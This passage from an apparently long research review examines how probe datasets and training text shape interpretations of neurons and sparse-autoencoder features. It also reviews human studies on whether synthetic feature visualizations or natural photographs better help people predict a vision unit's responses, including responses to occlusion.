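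Neo and colleagues relied on varied prompts, as well as the neurons' single function, to avoid the illusion. They ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a mixed corpus that includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. Of the 50 sets of top prompts they tabulated, the median set drew on four parts of The Pile. Four sets drew on only two parts, and one drew on nine.

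So these neurons fire strongly in several kinds of text, which is evidence against the simplest version of the illusion. But Neo and colleagues did not make a separate list for each part of The Pile, so they could not tell whether those lists would have suggested different descriptions. They also did not study activations below the top range.

No one seems to have directly replicated the BERT experiment in a current language model, with separate top-ten lists from several corpora and annotators who don't know which lists are random. So nobody knows how often interpretations of these models depend on the dataset searched. Most recent evidence is about sparse autoencoders and the text used to train them.

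### What an autoencoder learns from its text

The activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature is roughly max(0, ⟨w, h(x)⟩ + b), where h(x) is the layer's list of activations for the input x, and w and b are learned from the autoencoder's training text. Training on different text therefore produces a different feature, whereas using a different probe dataset changes only which inputs x the researcher sees.

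In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and the same settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens, one from The Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each reconstructed the layer's activations best on its own kind of text. On chat data, the chat autoencoder explained 81 per cent of the variance and the Pile autoencoder 75 per cent.

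In the more informative test, Kissane and colleagues measured how many features each autoencoder needed to rebuild the model's *refusal direction*, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. One feature from the chat autoencoder rebuilt it better than 32 from the Pile autoencoder.

They then read the top-activating examples of the most relevant features. For both autoencoders, they searched the same probe dataset of about four million tokens of chat data, so any difference came from the features. The chat autoencoder's top feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile autoencoder's top two fired at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

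Kissane and colleagues suspect that rarity is the reason. The Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, and an autoencoder with a limited number of features gains little by using one for something that rarely appears in its training data. In support of this, the Pile autoencoder did have a broader feature that responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared.

The amount of text matters as well as its kind. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of one web corpus with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched a feature in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's with the smaller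 samples, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the same features.

### Comparing with a change of random seed

Two autoencoders trained on different text will differ partly because of the text and partly by chance, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of the random start alone. They trained autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize their total similarity, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the weights that write it back. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of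 at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between the two autoencoders. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The features that fired least often were the least likely to be shared. Many unshared features still had good descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated to it.

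A claim about training text therefore needs a baseline, which means training at least two autoencoders on each corpus with different seeds and measuring how many features they share. Autoencoders from different corpora should share clearly fewer. Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder per dataset for each model, which they list as a limitation. An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain their result, because two other autoencoders also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile one did. One was trained only on the users' instructions, and the other on the base model's activations for the chat data. However, all of these comparisons rely on a single Pile autoencoder.

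*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures both effects in GPT-2 Small. It counts a feature as matched if the other autoencoder has any feature with a similar enough output direction. This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, so the paper's percentages can be compared only with each other.

| What differed between the two autoencoders | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both trained on OpenWebText | 54.9% |
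| Seed only, both trained on TinyStories | 55.7% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 23.6% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15.5% |
| TinyStories or The Pile | 11.5% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6.2% |

The training text clearly matters more than the seed here. The cleanest comparison is between OpenWebText and TinyStories, because both have a seed baseline. The share of matched features falls from about 55 per cent between seeds to about 15 per cent between the two datasets. TinyStories is an extreme choice because its stories are very simple, but autoencoders trained on The Pile and RedPajama, two broad mixtures, also matched on less than a third of their features. The exact figures are tentative because they come from only two seeds and one small model.

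The baseline also varies with the corpus. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with different seeds on several kinds of text. For Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders shared 29 per cent of their features when trained on text the model had written itself, but only 13 per cent when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to FLAN being unlike anything in the model's own training data. That may be right, although in other models web text gave about as much overlap as self-written text, and often slightly more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was around 10 per cent on every corpus. With a baseline that low, changing the corpus can hardly reduce the overlap much further, so even a strong effect of the text would barely show in a count of matched features.

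Counting also treats every feature as equally important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features were mostly rare and tied to surface forms such as particular strings. Together, though, they covered much the same few dimensions each time, and each autoencoder divided those dimensions into different features. This is a problem for anyone who wants to describe features one at a time.

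*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows why the extra seeds are worthwhile. It compared a normally trained model with an adversarially trained one, using three autoencoder seeds for each. The difference in reconstruction error held for all three seeds, but a secondary measure, the effect of removing features on the model's overall output, reversed direction in one. Running only that seed would have supported the opposite conclusion on the secondary measure.

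None of these comparisons shows whether a given feature keeps its meaning on new text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They chose one abstract property, whether a question can be answered, and tested Gemma 2 autoencoder features on several datasets that express it differently. They found that simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations outperformed the features.

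A readable description also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that autoencoder features from a network with random weights can get readability scores similar to those from a trained one. A random network has learned nothing, so its features' readability must come mostly from the text. Similarly, random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons.

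### Would one large mixed corpus be enough?

Searching a large and varied corpus helps, because it is less likely to leave out important kinds of text. A researcher who searches The Pile will not mistake a neuron for a detector of song titles merely because the corpus held only questions from Quora. But one kind of text can still fill a pooled top ten even in a very large corpus, as in the worked example with two corpora.

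A unit's top examples may all be of one kind because that kind is the most common in the dataset. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to two kinds of text, and one of them makes up 99 per cent of the relevant passages. The chance that all ten top examples are of that kind is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Even if the rarer kind makes up a tenth of the passages, it will be missing from the list about a third of the time.

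A unit's top-activating examples may also come mostly from the kind of passage that activates it most strongly, even if another kind is just as common. Suppose a unit responds to two equally common kinds of passage. Its activations on each follow a normal curve with the same spread, but one kind averages one standard deviation higher. In a corpus of about 86,000 passages, the cut-off for the top ten is roughly 4.5 standard deviations above the lower average. Passages above that cut-off are almost 70 times as common in the higher kind, so it will usually fill the list. With 100 million passages, the cut-off is higher and the ratio rises to about 300.

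Real activations may not follow a normal curve, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact shape. The remedy is still to make a separate list of top-activating examples for each source. This takes almost no extra work in The Pile, because every passage is labeled with the part it belongs to. Separate lists can still miss a rare kind of text within one part.

Mixing datasets helps less with an autoencoder's dependence on its training data. The Pile is a large mixed corpus, and the autoencoder trained on it failed on refusals. Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing training activations for variety instead of at random, which gave their autoencoders an unusual share of large activations. The descriptions of the features scored better in 79 per cent of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train one autoencoder and reuse it for any purpose, but their results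 made them doubt that this would work. They recommend training on text from the relevant domain when a general autoencoder falls short, and suggest much larger autoencoders or fine-tuning as alternatives still to be tested.

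## Do people predict a unit's response better from synthetic or from natural images?

Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a unit's response better from photographs than from feature visualizations. This surprised them, as they had included photographs only as a simple baseline. Their study was the first to test whether people learn more from feature visualizations about units inside an image network, rather than about its final output. Feature visualizations don't come from a dataset, so they seem to avoid the problem that a unit's top examples change with the collection searched, but that doesn't mean people learn more from them.

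### The forward-prediction task

In a forward-prediction task, a person studies an explanation of a system and then predicts what the system will do with a new input. In Borowski and colleagues' version, one side of the screen shows nine *reference images* that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. In the middle are two new photographs, the *query images*, one with high activation and one with low. The participant picks the photograph that activates the unit more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the correct answer. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

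The units were channels of Inception V1, with the activation averaged over all positions in the image. In the natural condition, the references were photographs from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. In the synthetic condition, they were feature visualizations made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method, including images optimized for the lowest activation. The queries were photographs in both conditions, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people understand a unit's behaviour on natural inputs.

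They also made the task as easy as they could, to estimate the most that such images can help. The correct query had between the 91st and 110th highest activation of the 50,000 photographs, and the wrong one was among the 20 lowest.

### Better, faster and more confident with photographs

The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 units. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with natural references and 82 per cent with synthetic ones. Without references they were close to chance, so the queries alone were not enough to identify the answer. With natural references, their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster, and they more often rated themselves very confident.

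The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many references people saw.

| References shown | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| One high only (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

These percentages understate the differences, because half of all guesses are correct. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

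$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad k = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

On this simple model, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 84 per cent of trials with natural references and 64 per cent with synthetic ones. With a single reference, the shares were 46 and 30 per cent, although the question was easy. The 30 per cent figure is for one synthetic image, which is often all that publications show for a unit.

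Accuracy with natural references was almost the same in both experiments, but accuracy with synthetic references was ten points lower in the second. The inclusion of 13 lay people in the second experiment probably doesn't explain the drop, because experts and lay people performed about equally well (p = 0.44) and both groups did better with natural references. The two experiments used different selections of units, which may matter more.

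Borowski and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that published visualizations look clear because researchers choose the clearest. People did slightly better on units hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for either synthetic reference images (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59). With ten participants and nine hand-picked units, the test could have missed a modest difference. People did worse with synthetic images than with natural ones even on the hand-picked units.

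Participants never had to say what a unit responds to, so they could choose the right photograph without being able to describe why it was right. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when someone chose correctly. Opinions of the synthetic images varied widely. The average rating was near the middle of a scale from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive), and a few people found the images exhausting to work with.

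### Larger and newer networks are no easier to read

Most of the work on feature visualization had used Inception V1, a small network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, including Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million captioned images. Two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

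There were reasons to expect that people would predict units' responses better in larger networks and in networks trained on more data. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognize.

More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit. With natural references, the workers were right around 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs scored slightly worse. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller effects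 of scale. But the networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, and the more accurate ones showed no sign of being easier to interpret.

Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images in all seven networks where Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. They did not test synthetic images on the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them for these models.

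Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this result. Settings that work for GoogLeNet often fail on other networks, so Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the optimization separately for every unit. They chose the most diverse set of synthetic images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Even so, the synthetic images were less useful than natural ones for helping people recognize what other images would activate the unit.

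Synthetic images from a network trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more helpful than those from the same network with ordinary training. This would be expected if ordinary visualizations are less helpful than photographs partly because they contain patterns that people can't interpret. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for the network trained to resist adversarial examples.

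### Replacing the human raters

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The 2023 study released its responses as a dataset so that others could develop an automatic measure. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues made an early attempt in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), using a standard measure of how similar two images look. This measure matched human accuracy for the early layers of one network, ResNet-50, but was less accurate for later layers.

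Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), got much further with DreamSim, a newer similarity measure that its developers had fitted to human judgements. Their *Machine Interpretability Score* has a computer do the same task as the participants. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the high and low reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ the correct and wrong queries. For each query q, the computer finds its average similarity to a set of references, s(q, E). The estimated probability of a correct choice is

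$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,]\big),$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. The constant α is the only number fitted to the human responses, and a random 5 per cent of the rated units was enough to fit it.

The score closely matches human accuracy in the 2023 data, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Even a perfect predictor could reach only about 0.82 on single units, because 30 answers per unit give a noisy estimate of accuracy. For example, if people's true accuracy on a unit is 80 per cent, the measured figure will typically be off by about seven points.

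Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which units people would find easy or hard. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. The participants found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder, and the correlation with the score was 0.85.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human raters. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, whereas the tests with people had found no relationship across nine networks. The best units were about equally readable across networks, so much of the difference between networks came from a subset of units with scores near chance. In an exploratory comparison, sparse-autoencoder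 features scored no better overall than the layers they came from.

The score only compares how images look. If it predicts human accuracy about as well as the noise allows, people may also be matching pictures rather than working out what the unit detects. A network with random weights scores well above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. A high score therefore means that a unit's strongest images resemble one another and differ from its weakest ones. Strong inputs can resemble one another without the unit having a specific role, as with the random directions in BERT.

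### Answers by elimination

The terms in the formula can be put in a different order:

$$[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\,] + [\,s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\,].$$

The first bracket is large when the correct query looks more like the high references than the wrong query does. The second is large when the wrong query looks more like the low references than the correct query does, and it doesn't involve the high references. A unit could therefore score well even if its strongest images were useless, because the low references can be enough to rule out the wrong query.

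People also scored above 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, without informative high references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) kept the low references but replaced the high ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 of 50,000. These images contained little or no information about what activates the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

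Subtracting the new baselines changes which network appears easier to interpret. The 2023 study found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than the transformer, with 83 per cent against 80. After Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines, the transformer leads, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. The gap between the networks is small both before and after subtraction. Subtraction also assumes that people eliminate answers as often when the high references are informative as when they are not, which may not be true. It is therefore safest to treat a difference of a few points as weak evidence about which network is easier to interpret.

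The possibility that participants chose by elimination is a weaker objection to the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Some conditions in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment had no low references, so participants had nothing to match the wrong query against. Photographs still helped more than synthetic images, whether participants saw one reference or nine.

Colin and colleagues later designed tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. In one, a participant studies a sparse-autoencoder feature and then clicks on the part of a new photograph where they think it is active. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a standard vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks of about the same size. This supports the 2023 finding that newer networks aren't easier to interpret, using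 a different task and different units. It doesn't show whether synthetic or natural images help more, because every participant saw both kinds together, along with heatmaps marking where the feature was active.

The results also cast doubt on whether confidence is a sign of understanding. In a companion task, people described features in words and rated how sure they were. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task. In the 2023 data, confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when the references were photographs, but for at most two networks when the references were synthetic.

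### Have newer synthetic images caught up?

The synthetic images in these comparisons came from the 2017 method or adaptations of it. Newer methods produce images that look far more like real objects. Of the recent methods tested on people, VITAL is the best known.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image to match real reference images instead of maximizing the unit's activation. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to the reference images, then adjusts the new image until it produces a similar distribution of responses in each channel. This discourages the repeated eyes or fur seen in older visualizations, because real photographs rarely contain so many copies of one thing. For a unit inside the network, the reference images are the 50 image patches that activate it most. The method also gives more weight to responses that contribute to the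 unit's activation, so background such as the grass behind an animal is less likely to appear.

In the main user study, 58 people rated how well an image of a class fitted the class name and how well an image of an inner unit fitted the patches that most activate it. They also described images of classes in their own words. VITAL did better on all three tasks than MACO, the phase-only variant of the 2017 recipe. On the two class tasks, it also did better than DeepInversion, which matches simpler statistics of a network's responses.

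The rating of inner units is most relevant here, but it is nearly circular. People judged how closely the image resembled the unit's top-activating patches, and VITAL builds its image from patches selected in the same way. A good rating shows that the optimization worked, but it doesn't show whether someone could use the image to predict the unit's response to a new photograph.

A second study did ask 42 people for predictions, in a task where part of a photograph was covered. For nine inner units, people were correct 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. The design suggests that each person judged three units per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight correct answers out of 126.

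Some of VITAL's lead could also come from poorly tuned alternatives. Görgün and colleagues report that their MACO and 2017-style images usually activated inner units less than the top 50 photographs did. In the 2023 study, synthetic images had to activate a unit at least as strongly as the top photograph did.

A different approach uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, guide such a model towards images that activate a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature. In effect, they sample from

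$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where p(x) is how likely the image x is according to the diffusion model, f(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours high activation. The result should be a typical image for the feature rather than the most extreme one.

Four people and two AI models rated sets of these images for 100 features of the network DINOv3, without knowing which method had produced each set. The people rated these images 2.92 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Zhou and colleagues asked raters whether the images in a set clearly shared a meaning, but didn't ask them to predict activations. A generator trained on natural images can easily produce a clear set with the wrong meaning, so clarity alone isn't evidence that the images describe the feature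 correctly.

No one has tested whether people predict a unit's response as well from VITAL's or the diffusion method's images as from photographs. So it isn't known whether the gap has closed, and improvements over older synthetic images don't show that it has. The gap might well be smaller now, since people find the newer images much easier to recognize.

If VITAL did match photographs, the result would be hard to interpret as a success for synthesis. VITAL's images take their content from a dataset's top-activating patches, and a different dataset could supply different patches. Feature visualization was originally attractive because it didn't depend on searching a dataset.

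### The queries came from the same place as the photographs

The advantage of photographs may depend on how the test was built. In both the original experiments and the nine-network study, the natural references came from the same dataset as the correct queries and from the same extreme end of the unit's activations, while the synthetic references matched the queries in neither respect.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that explanations are mainly supposed to help people understand how units respond to natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. They added that supporters of synthetic images see the images' independence from the dataset as a strength, because it is supposed to show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, synthetic images should also help people predict responses to photographs.

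The reply is a convincing defence of natural queries in general, but less so of queries taken from the same small group of extreme images as the references. In the standard version of the 2023 study, the references were among the 180 ImageNet training photographs that most activate a unit, and the correct query came from the next 20. To test how much this choice matters, Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew queries from the 99th percentile of activations for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. Photographs at that percentile still activate the unit very strongly, but they rank around 12,800th out of 1.28 million.

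With less extreme queries, accuracy fell sharply for natural references and close to chance for synthetic ones. It fell further for natural references at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where synthetic images were not tested. Units that people found easy in the standard version did not reliably remain easy. Natural images still gave higher accuracy than synthetic ones when the queries were less extreme, so their advantage doesn't come entirely from pairing extreme references with extreme queries. But the high scores in the standard version depend heavily on that pairing for both kinds of image.

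Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder queries were unfair. If a unit had a separate cluster of very high activations, produced by a different kind of image, the references would be irrelevant to queries outside it. They found only a single peak that tapers off smoothly. But a mixture of two kinds of input can also produce a single smooth peak, as in the earlier example of two equally common kinds with average activations one standard deviation apart. There, the weaker kind would supply about a quarter of the queries at the 85th percentile but only about 7 per cent at the 99th. Such a mixture could make the hardest queries somewhat unfair, but it would explain little of the sharp fall at the 99th percentile.

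None of these studies tested the effect of changing the dataset. They all took their natural reference images and queries from ImageNet, so they can't separate knowledge about the unit from knowledge about ImageNet. The 2023 study gives an example of this possible confusion. A unit that responds to feathers would probably have photographs of birds as its top-activating images, because that is where feathers appear in ImageNet. A participant who concludes that the unit detects birds will choose the query with a bird in it and be marked correct.

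In a dataset with feather dusters, feathered hats and birds seen only as distant silhouettes, the same participant would often be wrong, and a synthetic image of feather texture might be the better guide. An experiment could test this by keeping the same references and drawing the queries once from ImageNet and once from such a dataset. If accuracy with photographs fell much more than accuracy with synthetic images, much of the ten-point advantage would be due to the dataset rather than to the photographs.

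## Do these images help people predict the effect of hiding part of an input?

These images help a little, and synthetic images help no more than photographs. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues took two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each, and asked people which copy would activate a unit more. People were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images and 66 to 68 per cent of the time with them, whichever kind they saw.

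*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. Asking people to predict the effect of hiding part of an input is the most direct test of that claim. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that anyone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict the effect of changing that cause. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should lower its activation far more than covering the paws. If synthetic images isolate the eyes where photographs show whole dogs, people who see the synthetic images should predict this better.

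In the earlier comparison, people did better with photographs than with feature visualizations (92 per cent against 82). That result could not settle whether the images help people predict the effect of hiding part of an input, because the two query images were different photographs and people could pick the one that looked more like the references overall. Comments on that study from Chris Olah and others prompted the new one, in which both queries are copies of the same photograph.

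### One photograph, two covered patches

To make a trial, a program takes one of the 20 photographs that most activate a unit, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet's training set. It covers a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square's side is 40 per cent of the image's side, so it hides 16 per cent of the picture. Write x(p) for the photograph x with the square at position p. The program finds the two positions

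$$p^+ = \arg\max_p f(x(p)), \qquad p^- = \arg\min_p f(x(p)),$$

where f is the unit's activation. The copy with the square at p⁻ has lost the part that matters most to the unit, and the copy with the square at p⁺ has lost the part that matters least. The participant sees the original photograph with the two copies below it, and chooses the copy that "the machine" would favour. The right answer is the copy with the square at p⁺.

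Beside the photographs are the references, which differ between five conditions.

| Condition | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | nine feature visualizations made with the 2017 method, including its diversity term |
| Natural | nine photographs that strongly activate the unit |
| Mixed | five such photographs and four feature visualizations |
| Blurred | nine such photographs, blurred except for the one square that keeps the activation highest |
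| None | no references |

The 18 units came from nine layers of Inception V1, one from each of two branches in each layer (branches are groups of filters that work side by side within a layer). Each participant saw only one condition and answered one question about each unit, without feedback.

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and set five exclusion rules before collecting any data. Participants had to get all four practice trials right in a single block within five attempts, except in the condition without references, where the practice trials had no obvious answer. They had to answer two of three very easy "catch" trials correctly, and they could not choose the same side on every trial. They also had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment, with lower minimums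 when there were no references. The analysis uses 50 people per condition who passed every check. The two lead authors also answered all the trials in every condition, to estimate how well a person could do with full knowledge of the task.

### A gain of about seven points

With synthetic images, the crowdworkers were right 67 per cent of the time, according to the results section of Zimmermann and colleagues' study. The abstract says 68 per cent, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion. With natural, mixed or blurred references, they were right 66 or 67 per cent of the time. Without references, they were right 60 per cent of the time, the only result that differed significantly from the others.

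Under the simple model of guessing used for the earlier experiments, people knew the answer in 20 per cent of trials with no references and in 34 per cent with synthetic images. The images helped somewhat, but people who saw them still had to guess about two thirds of the time.

The margins of error are three to five points for each condition. From these, the difference between synthetic and natural references is roughly zero to one point, give or take five or six. This rules out an advantage as large as ten points for synthetic images on these units, but not an advantage of two or three. The margins reflect variation between participants, and a different set of 18 units might move the result further.

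Perhaps most surprisingly, the blurred photographs helped people no more than ordinary photographs did. The blurring highlighted the part of each photograph that mattered most, which should have removed much of the confusion between dogs and dogs' eyes. That confusion therefore can't be the whole reason people found the task hard.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. The two lead authors beat the crowdworkers by only one to six points. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier task online, asking 130 people for each kind of reference which of two pictures activates a unit more strongly. Participants were right 84 per cent of the time with photographs and 65 per cent with synthetic images, so crowdworkers can evidently use photographs well for that task.

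That 19-point lead for photographs disappeared when people had to judge which part of a picture mattered. Photographs were more helpful only in the earlier task, although *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes both studies as finding them more helpful. People may have learned from the photographs mainly what kind of scene activates a unit, which doesn't help when both queries show the same scene. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

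### How far people get without references

People without references scored well above 50 per cent because the photograph itself gives clues. Important objects draw people's attention and also affect the network's response, while a patch of empty sky rarely does either. To measure how much these clues help, Zimmermann and colleagues scored several strategies that ignore the references.

One strategy picks the copy whose main object is more visible. Three of the researchers judged this by eye for all 180 photographs, and the strategy was right 63 per cent of the time. Another picks the copy whose square covers the region with less pixel variation, and it was also right 63 per cent of the time. A third picks the copy that keeps the centre of the photograph visible, and a fourth picks the one that keeps visible the region where a model of human gaze predicts people will look. A person could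 therefore come within four percentage points of the accuracy in the synthetic condition without looking at any feature visualizations.

The main-object strategy may be even better than that. When the researchers combined their three judgements by majority vote, the strategy was right 70 per cent of the time, higher than the crowdworkers' average in any condition. The comparison is not quite fair, because a majority vote cancels individual mistakes and the crowdworkers answered alone. But 58 of the 180 photographs had no clear main object, and for those the researchers chose at random. On the other 122, keeping the main object visible must have been right in about three quarters of the trials or more.

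Participants may well have relied on such strategies even when they had references. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of decision-makers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No average was above 0.40. Of the strategies compared, people's choices agreed most with the one based on human gaze. People who saw synthetic images agreed with one another less than those who saw natural or mixed references did. If the synthetic images had clearly shown the cause, people who saw the same ones should have chosen the same answer.

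### Some units and some patches are easier than others

Accuracy depended much more on the unit than on the type of reference. Most units were near the average or only slightly above chance, and a few were much easier. One easy unit, in the eighth of the nine layers, seems to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern that is clearly visible in both the references and the queries. For one unit in the second layer, people chose the wrong copy clearly more often than they would have by chance. Perhaps that unit responds to a texture in the background, while people were trying to keep an object in view.

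High accuracy on a unit doesn't show that the images explained it, because people may do just as well on that unit without them. Accuracy was similar across the five conditions for most units. But with only 50 answers per unit in each condition, the difference between two conditions on a single unit has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. The experiment could therefore easily miss it if synthetic images explained some of the 18 units well and misled people about others.

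The size of the effect that people had to predict also mattered. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it as

$$d = \frac{f(x(p^+)) - f(x(p^-))}{f(x)},$$

the difference in activation between the two copies as a share of the activation for the whole photograph. It varied widely, even though every photograph was among the unit's strongest. People tended to be right more often when d was larger, especially for units in the pooling branch.

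When d is small, the question can be nearly meaningless. Suppose a unit responds to fur, and fur fills the photograph. The activation is averaged over all positions, so covering 16 per cent of the image lowers it by roughly 16 per cent wherever the square goes. One copy will still score slightly higher, and the experiment counts that copy as correct, but someone who knows that the unit responds to fur has no way to choose between them. Some of the errors therefore come from the test rather than from the references.

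The square patch also limits the test, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because its size and shape are fixed and it may cover only part of what matters, or much more. Supporters of synthetic images value them for showing fine distinctions, such as whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face. In a close-up, a square of this size over the eye would also hide much of the face, so people would give the same answer whichever they thought the unit responded to. The experiment therefore tests whether people know roughly where the cause is, and more precise knowledge would not improve their answers.

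Covering a region with a flat square also adds four straight edges that were not in the photograph, and a unit in an early layer might respond to them. The change in activation would then combine the effect of losing the hidden content with the response to the square. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the covered images were too unnatural by comparing the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and found agreement for 97.8 per cent of images. This is reassuring about the network's output, but an individual unit could react to the edges without changing the labels.

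### Later versions of the task

The 2021 study tested one network and one way of making synthetic images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) extended the task to three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They did so to compare MACO, their phase-only method, with the 2017 method and with no images.

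Their pilot study had 42 participants and placed the squares as in 2021. Even people who saw no reference images were right 83 per cent of the time, because the square that mattered least often fell on the background, which made the answer easy to guess. In the main experiment, Fel and colleagues therefore put that square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who had scored significantly below chance. Compared with no images, MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. When the images were shown without a mask that fades out unimportant areas, the odds were about 2.5 times as high as with no images. The 2017 method was not significantly better than no images. The transformer was the hardest network to predict.

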